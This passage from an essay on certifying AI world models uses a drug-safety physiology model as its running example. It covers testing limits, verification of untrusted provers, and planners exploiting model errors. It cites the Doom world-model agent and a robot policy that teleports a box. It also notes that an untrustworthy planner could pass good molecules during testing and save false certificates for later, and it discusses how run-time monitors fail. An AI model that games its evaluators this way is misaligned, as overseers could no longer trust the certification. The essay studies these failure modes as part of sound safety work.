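The rule works best for harms that almost never happen without the drug. Heart attacks also happen without it, so researchers have to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, which requires many more patients. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack without the drug during the same period, ruling out an extra 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take more than 5 million people in each group, even if the observed rates were identical.

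Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers often want the most critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Even 10,000 computers running at once would need 34 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates in any practical amount of time.

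The limit in the drug example is far less strict. The largest trials of Covid-19 vaccines enrolled more than 30,000 people, so testing one molecule to this standard is expensive but possible, at least for harms that are rare without the drug. However, such a trial tests the molecule rather than the model. If every molecule needed its own trial of 30,000 people, the certificate would mainly help companies choose which molecules to try. The model is much more valuable if tests on some molecules justify confidence in its predictions about others.

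Suppose researchers pick 100 certified molecules at random and give each to 300 patients, none of whom is harmed. These 30,000 harm-free courses do not show that certified molecules harm fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients on average, because courses of the same molecule are not independent tests of the model. If 1 certified molecule in 1,000 poisoned everyone who took it, the average rate of harm would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times that limit, but a random sample of 100 molecules would still have a 90% chance of including none of the poisons. Giving 30,000 different molecules to one patient each would solve the statistical problem, but chemists would have to make 30,000 new drugs.

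Testing the model on medicines that patients already take would be much cheaper, because hospitals have records of millions of courses of treatment. But the AI system that built the model may have learned from those records, or from papers about them, so a good score could reflect memory rather than an ability to predict. Testers could use only side effects that doctors discovered after the system's training data ended, but this would leave far fewer cases.

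### Checking an untrusted learner's model

Computer scientists have studied how much data someone needs to check a model that a more powerful but untrusted party has learned. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) call this PAC verification, after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. A prover with plenty of data proposes a rule, such as one that predicts from a molecule and a patient's test results whether the patient's liver will fail. A verifier with much less data can question the prover before accepting or rejecting the rule.

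Both take their cases from the same unknown distribution *D*. The error *L*(*h*) is the probability that *h* gives the wrong answer for a new case from *D*. The verifier wants a rule that satisfies:

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε

Here *L*(*H*) is the lowest error that any rule in an agreed class *H* can achieve, and ε is how far above that an acceptable rule's error may be. If the prover is honest, the verifier should obtain a rule with error of at most *L*(*H*) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, the chance that the verifier accepts a worse rule should be at most δ, however much computing power the prover has.

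When the class contains a perfect rule, the verifier can easily check a proposed rule by counting its mistakes on a sample of order 1/ε² cases. The amount of data needed to learn such a rule grows with *d*, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is and can be arbitrarily large. A weak verifier can therefore check a rule that it could never have learned from its own data. This strongly supports the idea that people can test a model they could not have built.

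If no rule in the class is perfect, the verifier can measure that a rule is wrong in 15% of cases, but that doesn't show whether another rule would do much better. Sometimes the prover can show that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose every rule has the form "doses above *t* are harmful". If 5% of all cases are patients who came to harm on low doses, and another 5% are patients who took higher doses safely, then every such rule must be wrong at least 5% of the time, because no choice of *t* gets both kinds of case right. The verifier only has to check those two percentages.

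Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to rules made of *d* separate thresholds. The verifier needs about √*d* cases, whereas learning takes about *d*. For 10,000 thresholds, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error, plus ε. The researchers also construct a class of rules for which verification takes almost as much data as learning, whatever data the prover has. The best rule in that class depends on how common each kind of case is, and the verifier must estimate this from its own samples.

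Regulators can avoid part of this difficulty because they only need to know whether the physiology model's error is below a fixed limit, not whether another model would do better. They can measure the error, but they need many cases to check a limit as low as 1 in 10,000.

The research also suggests a way to use experiments that only the prover can perform. For one broad class of functions, the verifier chooses questions for the prover to answer and includes some whose answers the verifier already knows, which lets it catch a prover that lies too often. Similarly, regulators could send a drug company coded samples to analyse, including a few they had already analysed themselves.

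All these guarantees concern new cases from *D*. If the test patients all had healthy kidneys, the guarantee covers only people with healthy kidneys. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a scheme that loosens this restriction. A learner publishes a model with a certificate, and each user checks both against a small sample from their own distribution, as a hospital could with its own patients. If the check succeeds, the model is very likely to be valid for that user, even if the learner cheated or used data from quite different people.

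The user may need far less data than the learner. Many learning algorithms run a long series of queries on the data, each of which may depend on earlier results. For *k* queries, the learner needs data in proportion to about √*k*, and the user in proportion to log *k*. With a million queries, √*k* is 1,000 and log *k* is about 14. But the user has to do roughly as much computing as the learner did, and needs a sample from the distribution in question, which nobody has for molecules that don't exist yet.

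Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that distribution shift will happen, since using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They note, for example, that a self-driving car's safety record may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A planner searching for molecules may also favour those that the model wrongly passes.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

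Test results would carry over to new molecules much better if the model had learned the mechanisms that operate in the body, but a model can score very well without learning them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions. Likewise, a physiology model that always predicted "no liver failure" would be right for almost every patient.

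The same researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, turned routes between them into sequences of moves such as "north" and "east", and trained the networks to predict the next move without a map. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from a network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

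The streets leading out of an intersection are the same whichever way one reached it. To see whether the networks had learned this, Vafa and colleagues compared the onward routes each network allowed after two different routes to the same place. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10, and another network, trained on random walks through the city, scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also took routes from the real map, added random errors at the rate the network made them, and recovered a much more accurate map, so occasional random errors could not explain the strange streets.

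They then forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. Without detours, 99% of each network's routes were valid. Replacing 1% of turns cut this to 66% for the shortest-path network, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk network handled detours far better, presumably because it had trained on many more unusual routes. A test on ordinary journeys would have missed this difference. Tests on familiar molecules may likewise miss errors that a model would make on a new kind of molecule.

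In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched those predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on a single mass and not on the distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

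This failure can be avoided. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to the original researchers' choice to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which meant the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Their network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Isaac Newton did.

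These results are encouraging for people who hope that AI can learn real mechanisms, but Liu and colleagues could tell that the network had found the right law because Newton had already found it. If a physiology model described some unknown process in the liver without learning its mechanism, much as ellipses describe orbits without explaining them, pharmacologists would have no correct law to compare it with.

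Even correct forecasts of what happens in ordinary practice may not show what a drug does. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. If doctors mostly give a drug to young people, a model may correctly forecast few heart attacks among patients who take it and still be wrong about what would happen if older people took it too. Randomised trials help because chance decides who gets the drug. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 163 works for *Towards Safe World Models*, also conclude that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. A model may be accurate on average but omit a fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

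### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a useful test of how well learned models predict cases outside their training data. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the air will move and warm up, while the newer AI models learn from records of past weather. A heatwave that breaks a location's temperature record is hotter than any weather an AI model was trained on for that location.

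*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which was better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models did better under typical conditions, according to the University of Geneva's account of the study, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. A tester who looked only at average scores might therefore have chosen the AI models even for predicting record-breaking weather, where they were worse.

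But the study covered deterministic models, which give a single forecast with no probabilities, as Physics World notes. A deterministic model trained to keep its average error low tends to predict something near the middle of the plausible outcomes, and so to miss extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores deterministic models differently and reaches a different conclusion. It turns each forecast into probabilities, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts, and then scores those probabilities. In most settings, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts, and the ranking changed little even at record-breaking thresholds.

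More recent evidence favours AI more strongly, at least for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compares AI models that give probabilities with the European centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts that show the range of possible weather. The AI models missed far fewer record-breaking events, and their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as forecast. Learned models can therefore extrapolate to at least some records. But breaking a record by half a degree is a fairly small step beyond past experience, and a molecule that works in an entirely new way may be a much larger one.

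*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) argues that the evaluation method affects which models rank highest. For certification, the choice of method depends on how people will use the model. Scoring a model after correcting its usual bias is fair if the users will make the same correction. But if a verifier takes probabilities directly from a physiology model, those probabilities have to be right without correction. People can choose the method without understanding how the model works inside, but they need to know a good deal about statistics and the certificate's purpose.

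Weather forecasters also have much better data than drug regulators, because they can compare their forecasts with the actual weather all over the world every day. If forecasters still disagree about which models predict extremes best, regulators will find it much harder to settle whether a model is right about harms that affect 1 patient in 10,000.

### True models and adequate models

Some philosophers doubt that testing can ever establish that a model of nature is correct. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate numerical models of natural systems. By "verify" they meant establishing that a model is true, which is much more than proving what follows from it. They thought this was possible only in closed systems, such as mathematics and logic, where people know all the components. Natural systems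 are open, because people never know all the inputs and have to make assumptions even to interpret their measurements.

They pointed out that a model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons, for instance because two errors cancel out. Suppose the physiology model underestimates both how fast the liver makes a toxic by-product and how fast healthy kidneys remove it. Its predictions for people with healthy kidneys could be very accurate. But people whose kidneys barely work remove little of the by-product, so the second error would no longer offset the first, and the model would predict too low a level. A model with neither error might fit the data from people with healthy kidneys equally well, and more of that data wouldn't help anyone choose between the two models.

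Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that successful predictions can confirm a model, meaning they make it more likely that the model is right. They objected to language that suggests certainty, especially when governments use models to make decisions. Their argument is a good reason not to call the physiology model "proven", but it doesn't show that people should never rely on it. Engineers rely on models that are strictly false, such as those that treat air as a continuous fluid instead of a collection of molecules.

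Testers would do better to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose than whether it is true. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, has argued for this approach in work on climate models since 2009. Kepler's ellipses are adequate for finding Mars in the night sky, but not for landing a spacecraft on it. The model with the two cancelling errors may be adequate for choosing a dose for patients with healthy kidneys but dangerous for other patients.

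Validation is possible on Parker's view because people can have good evidence that a model is adequate without knowing that everything in it is true. But a good fit with past data is evidence of adequacy only if there are reasons to think that a model with that fit would also succeed at the new task. Toxicologists can give such reasons for close relatives of existing medicines, since they know a lot about how these molecules behave and can test many similar ones. For molecules that work in new ways, they would have to argue that the same mechanisms still apply, and they might need the untested parts of the model to do so.

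### Whether the model gives credence to established science

Testers can also compare the model with what scientists already know, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for Level 2 world models. Ideally, the learned system gives each theory *T* a probability *P*(*T* | *D*), where *D* now stands for the data the system has received, and testers check whether established theories get a high enough probability.

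This could reveal errors that ordinary prediction tests miss. For instance, the transformer trained on orbits failed only when Vafa and colleagues compared it with Newtonian mechanics. Their method differs from the one for Level 2 because their transformer did not assign probabilities to explicit theories, but both methods compare a learned system with a theory that people already trust.

The exact probability of any detailed theory may be tiny because there are so many slight variations on it, so testers would do better to compare rival theories. For example, the liver turns a small part of each dose of paracetamol into a poison, which it normally neutralises. Pharmacologists could write one model that includes this poison and one that leaves it out, then check how much more probability the system assigns to the first. Toxicologists can judge the answer without reading the system's code.

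Nobody has a rule for how much credence is enough. Until the 1980s, many doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A system that had given the old account little credence in 1980 would have failed the test even though it was right. So if a system rejects an accepted theory, people have to find out which of the two is wrong, and they may need new experiments to do it.

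A system may also pass because it learned from the textbooks. A more demanding test would use discoveries it could not have read about. Pharmacologists who found a new mechanism could delay publication to check whether the system had given it a reasonable probability from the raw data alone. A series of successes would be much better evidence than agreement about paracetamol. But new mechanisms are rare, their discoverers usually want to publish quickly, and each mechanism can serve as a secret test only until the next system trains on it.

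## What happens when a planner searches the model for its errors

When pharmacologists test the model on old medicines or unpublished discoveries, they choose the test cases. Once the model is in use, the planner chooses the cases, and it picks molecules because the model rates them well. A molecule may get a good rating because it is safe or because the model wrongly predicts that it is. A planner that searches widely for good ratings will find molecules of both kinds, even if it has no tendency to deceive.

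### A hundred false certificates

Suppose the model wrongly certifies one candidate in a million. Testers who tried 10,000 random candidates would have a 99% chance of finding no mistakes. By the rule of three, they would need three million correct results, with no mistakes, to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in a million. If the planner examines 100 million candidates, it will have about 100 wrongly certified ones to choose from.

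How much this matters depends on how the planner chooses among the certified molecules. If the model also correctly certifies a million of the candidates, a certified molecule drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. But the planner will choose the molecules with the largest predicted benefit, and the unsafe ones may well be near the top of that ranking. The property that makes a drug powerful often makes it dangerous too, so safe molecules tend to be less powerful. A molecule whose danger the model misses appears to be both powerful and safe. If the planner submits only the 100 molecules it ranks highest, in the worst case all of them are unsafe.

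Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for a planner taking advantage of errors in its world model. Ordinary optimisation is enough to cause it, though an untrustworthy planner could make it worse by deliberately looking for false certificates.

### The simulation lemma

Even without such a search, small errors add up over a long plan. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error), limits their total effect. Suppose that for every state and every dose, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true one. Then, by a simple version of the lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the gap after *n* steps is at most *n*ε. If the model counts patients as harmed from the moment they first come to serious harm, the real probability of such harm within *n* steps is at most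 the model's figure plus *n*ε.

This is because the model and a real patient can be paired so that they diverge at each step with probability at most ε. They then match for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the expression that Dalrymple and colleagues use. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step therefore gives a weak guarantee for a long plan. The estimate is pessimistic, since many errors are harmless.

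Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version for policies that run indefinitely:

|*J*(π) − *J*′(π)| ≤ *V*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) × E‖*P* − *P*′‖

Here *J*(π) is the average total score of a policy π in the real world, and *J*′(π) is its score in the model. *V*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible total. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The last term is the model's error at a single step, averaged over many states and actions. Jiang says the error grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic, because the highest possible total usually grows with the number of steps too. The certificate counts serious harm only once per course of treatment, so linear growth applies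 to the drug.

The average in the last term covers the states and actions that the policy π reaches in the real world. Testers have usually measured the error on other cases, such as patients taking existing medicines. Jiang explains that their measurement still bounds the average error if the test data cover the policy, meaning that π doesn't reach any situation vastly more often than that situation appears in the data. If π reaches no situation more than 10 times as often, the average error is at most 10 times what the testers measured.

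An optimising planner breaks the assumption that the model will be used on cases like those it was tested on. The planner chooses the policy after testing has finished, and its choice depends on the model's errors. Suppose the model is completely wrong about a kind of molecule that makes up one in a million test cases. This adds only one in a million to the measured error rate, but if the planner proposes that kind of molecule every time, the error rate in use is 100%.

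People could instead use the model's largest error over all states and actions, since no planner can find a larger one. But the survey notes that this error is hard to assess in practice. Finding it in a model of the body might take a search as thorough as the planner's. Lobel and Parr have since derived the tightest possible form of the bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), but using it still requires a value for the error.

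### Whether every imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second does better in reality. The paper proves that, over a continuous range of policies, a model must either rank them all correctly, rate them all as equally good, or be exploitable. Restricting the range to near-optimal policies doesn't change this. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

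The theorem is a bigger problem for planners that need the best option than for a certifier that can reject good options and still do its job. A certificate only has to keep unsafe molecules out, and a model can do that while ranking molecules badly. If a model overstates the risk of every molecule, and overstates some risks more than others, it will put some pairs in the wrong order without ever certifying an unsafe molecule. Sound over-approximations are wrong in this one-sided way.

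The paper also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. If the model's probabilities are never off by more than δ, and each step is worth at most one point, the model cannot rate one policy more than ε points better than another when it is actually more than ε points worse, as long as the plan is shorter than about √(ε/δ) steps. For δ of one in a million and ε of 0.01, that limit is about 100 steps. However, δ is again the largest error anywhere in the model, which nobody knows for a model of the body.

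### An agent trained in a model of Doom

The best-known example of exploitation comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a neural network to predict how the game would continue, and then trained an agent entirely inside that network.

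The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing, or that extinguished fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work, reports that the agent had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, while the part of the model that predicted the next moment had about 1.7 million. A planner can therefore exploit a model far more complex than itself, so making the certifying model as capable as the planner would not be enough to make it safe.

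Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at several temperatures and compared their average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent had a nearly perfect score in the model but scored below 210 in the real game, the average for an agent that moved at random. *World Models* explains that the monsters in the model never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent's search does not fully explain the result. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because the added randomness had made the model harder than the game. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that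 the agent learned less.

Adding randomness worked well, and it resembles building a cautious physiology model. But the researchers could only tell that a temperature of 1.15 was good by playing 100 real games at each temperature, and for a drug, the equivalent of a real game is a course of treatment.

### Robots in learned simulators

Learned simulators are now much better, and robotics researchers use them to evaluate control policies before running them on a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted Veo, its video generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record as the robot moved. The team compared the predictions for eight policies with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately on tasks like those in the training data.

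The team also changed the scenes, for example by adding a large soft toy, or an object that the policies had never seen and that the robot was told to handle. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure is rough because there were only four kinds of change. The simulator also had limits. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another.

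Newer simulators agree with reality even more closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard for eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), however, the average correlation was 0.602 for one version of the simulator and rose to 0.885 after the researchers also trained it on information about the state of the scene. The Veo paper cites similar work by the self-driving company Wayve, which uses a learned simulator and edited scenes to evaluate safety.

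These results are impressive for comparing policies, but a simulator can correlate well with reality and still be too favourable. If a physiology model predicted half the true rate of harm for every drug, its predictions would correlate perfectly with reality, but a drug that harmed 1 patient in 6,000 would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000 because its predicted rate would be 1 in 12,000. Robot simulators often err in this direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the simulators it compared made tasks easier than they are in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation. The Veo simulator instead predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a physics simulator as its standard instead of real robots, earlier models tended to show failed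 grasps as successes, most noticeably for policies that usually failed. Better training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still far larger than a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The policies in the Veo study had learned mainly from recordings of people operating real robots. They had not been selected for high scores in the simulator, so the study is evidence about ordinary test cases. A policy trained inside the simulator can still learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

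Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot's policy inside a learned model to pick up a box by its handle. The policy exploited errors in the model. In one case, it moved the hand into a lifting position and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in with an invisible force. The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and retrained the model with recordings of what happened. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The final policy picked up the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

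This shows that people can repair a learned model well enough for a useful policy to succeed in the real world. Eight successes in 10 would be far too low a rate where safety was at stake, but safety wasn't the aim. The larger difference from the drug example is that a robot can try a bad plan and only fail to lift a box. Toxicologists could test the planner's exploits on cells or animals, but they couldn't knowingly give them to patients.

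### Limiting how hard the planner optimises

One reply is to search less. A planner that examined 10,000 random candidates instead of 100 million would have only about a 1% chance of finding any false certificates. But it would also miss most of the best molecules, which are the reason for using it.

Another option is to keep the large search but pick at random from the top candidates instead of taking the best one. In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 certified molecules was unsafe. If people draw at random from the 10% of certified molecules with the largest predicted benefit, the chance of getting an unsafe one is at most 10 times higher, or 1 in 1,000, even if every unsafe molecule is in that group. A small program that anyone can check can make the draw. But the 1 in 10,000 figure is the error rate for random candidates. If an AI system generates the candidates, it may produce a batch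 in which the model is wrong about one in ten, and drawing at random from that batch won't help much.

Robotics researchers limit exploitation in other ways. *WoVR* (2026) trains the policy on shorter stretches of the model's predictions and keeps updating the model to match the policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate system to estimate how far each predicted stretch departs from reality, and gives the doubtful ones less weight when training the policy. Other methods treat any situation where the model is very uncertain as a dead end, so that the planner avoids it.

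The last two methods depend on recognising where the model is unreliable. Amigo and colleagues used a second, smaller model alongside the main one and found it "confidently wrong", because its predictions varied far too little for the size of its errors. A physiology model that lacks an enzyme could have the same fault, since nothing in the model would show that the enzyme was missing.

### Testing the planner's own proposals

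Testers can also take their cases from the planner's output. This addresses the broken assumption in the simulation lemma, because they measure the error on the molecules that people intend to use. The planner's search also makes errors easier to find. If one in ten of its proposals is a severe poison, testing 30 of them at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, whereas testing 30 random molecules would almost certainly find no false certificates. The testers don't have to understand the model or the planner.

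Subtler harms are still expensive to find, because the rule of three applies to the planner's proposals as well.

The test results also apply only to the planner that produced the proposals. After the testers find an error and the builders correct it, the planner searches the corrected model and may find another. Amigo and colleagues went through seven rounds for one robot and one task, and a new planner could require a new series of rounds. An untrustworthy planner could also submit good molecules during testing and save the false certificates for later. Testers could make this harder by secretly drawing the test cases from proposals the planner has already committed to.

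Builders can also search for errors without a planner. Amigo's team used virtual-reality headsets to move around inside their models and find places where the predictions failed. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using people's preferences to repair models that policies have exploited. Both methods suit errors that anyone can recognize, such as a teleporting box. But a toxicologist may have no idea whether a predicted series of enzyme levels for a new molecule is possible.

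### Halting when observations contradict the model

A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted and stops the system if they differ, so nobody has to find the error in advance. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted and switch to a backup controller.

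A missed ball loses one point, but in medicine the first sign that the model is wrong may be a patient with liver failure. Even then, a single case may not contradict the model, which allows for a rate of up to 1 in 10,000. Suppose the monitor stops the treatment at the third case among the first 3,000 patients. False alarms would be rare, because a drug right at the permitted limit has less than a 0.4% chance of triggering it. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, three patients have to suffer liver failure before the monitor stops the treatment, and there is a 42% chance that it won't do so within the first 3,000.

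Delays make this much worse. If liver failure appears six months after treatment and 10,000 people start the drug each month, 60,000 will have taken it before the first cases appear. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 60 of them will develop liver failure even if doctors stop prescribing the drug that day. Starting with 100 patients a month would reduce the expected number to less than one, but it would then take 25 years to treat 30,000 people. Delays can also be much longer than six months. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about three decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in some of their daughters.

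Monitoring can also come too late in faster systems. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its view. Its model predicts a clear path and its planner takes it. By the time the obstacle comes into view and the monitor correctly detects the mistake, the robot may be unable to stop. The monitor has to act while the backup can still work, so people need a trustworthy estimate of how long the backup takes and how quickly things can go wrong.

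Some errors never produce an observation that contradicts the model. The molecule that poisons the liver but leaves blood tests normal could make patients' livers fail while every observation agrees with the model. A monitor could catch this only if someone had thought to measure the liver another way, such as with a scan or a biopsy.

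## Reviewing the model part by part

A molecule that poisons the liver but leaves blood tests normal can get past both testers and monitors. Someone who reads the model might still catch the mistake, for instance by noticing that it assumes a damaged liver always leaks enzymes into the blood. But no toxicologist can read the model's two million lines and keep track of how they fit together. One proposal is to build the model from parts, each small enough for a specialist to read, and then combine the specialists' verdicts.

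### Line-by-line audit

An early version of Dalrymple's plan relied on this idea. As Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Davidad is Dalrymple's online name), advanced language models would gather scientific knowledge into one large formal model, and humans would verify it line by line. The model would grow through changes small enough for a single expert in the relevant field to understand fully. Software would record who had approved each change and what others had said about it.

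The parts would work at different scales. A robot's world model can usually leave out the molecules in the room, but if the robot is doing a chemistry experiment, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to how scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules, and molecules as made of atoms. In the drug example, the part describing the heart could take the drug's concentration in the blood as given, without simulating liver cells.

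Kolly and Segerie worry that the experts may not be able to read the language the model is written in. The plan would express uncertainty using infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of choosing actions by their worst-case results across many possible probabilities. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, claimed only three people in the world fully understood the main series of articles about it. Better software could hide the mathematics from a cardiologist, but someone would then have to check that what the cardiologist reads matches the formal text.

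### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Even if every specialist approves their part, the whole model may be wrong. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have used assume-guarantee reasoning to derive a claim about a whole system from claims about its parts. For each part, they state an assumption about what it receives from its neighbours and a guarantee about what it passes on, then prove that the guarantee holds as long as the assumption does.

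In the simplest case, part *M*₁ provides guarantee *G* whenever assumption *A* holds, and part *M*₂ always makes *A* true. When the two run together, *G* therefore always holds:

⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩ imply ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*G*⟩

Organs usually depend on each other, which makes the reasoning harder. When two guests each promise to come to a party if the other comes, both can stay home without breaking a promise. The usual solution is to make at least one guarantee depend only on what has happened so far.

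Suppose the new molecule can disturb the heart's rhythm at concentrations above 0.1 milligrams per litre of blood. The liver removes the molecule, but only from blood that the heart pumps through it. A liver specialist and a cardiologist might agree on these terms:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | At least 60 litres of blood an hour flow through the liver, and at most 3 mg of the drug an hour enters the blood | The concentration stays at or below 0.1 mg per litre |
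| Heart | The concentration has stayed at or below 0.1 mg per litre so far | The rhythm stays normal, and at least 60 litres an hour reach the liver, for at least the next minute |

The liver specialist has evidence that the liver removes at least half of the drug in the blood passing through it. Blood flows through the liver at 60 litres an hour, so the liver clears the drug from the equivalent of at least 30 litres an hour. At a concentration of 0.1 mg per litre, that amounts to at least 3 mg an hour. The liver then removes the drug at least as fast as it enters the blood, so the concentration can't rise any further. The cardiologist only needs evidence about how heart cells respond to the drug.

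The blood contains no drug at the start, so the heart pumps normally for the first minute. The drug concentration therefore stays within the limit for that minute, so the heart pumps normally for the second minute, and so on to the end of the treatment. A proof checker can confirm this argument, and nobody has to be an expert on both organs.

The hay fever drug terfenadine is a real case of this kind. The liver normally turned nearly all of it into a harmless compound, but some antibiotics and antifungal medicines block the enzyme responsible. In patients who also took one of these, terfenadine could build up and cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, and it left the US market in the late 1990s. The method can reveal hidden assumptions, because a specialist trying to prove the liver's guarantee would have had to state how much of the drug the liver removes, and might then have asked what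 could reduce that amount.

However, it does this only for the quantities in the table. If the liver also turned the molecule into a by-product that stops the heart, patients would die even if everything the two specialists wrote about the original molecule were correct.

Most guarantees about bodies also have exceptions. Suppose each of *N* parts has a probability of at most *p* of breaking its guarantee during a course of treatment, even when its assumptions hold. The chance that at least one does is then at most *Np*. For this bound to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 parts, *p* can be no more than 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, testing one part to that standard would take about 30 million courses without a failure. If only 20 parts matter for a given molecule, the number falls to about 600,000, still far more than any normal trial could provide, so the specialists would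 have to rely mostly on what they know about the mechanisms.

### What the audit would cost

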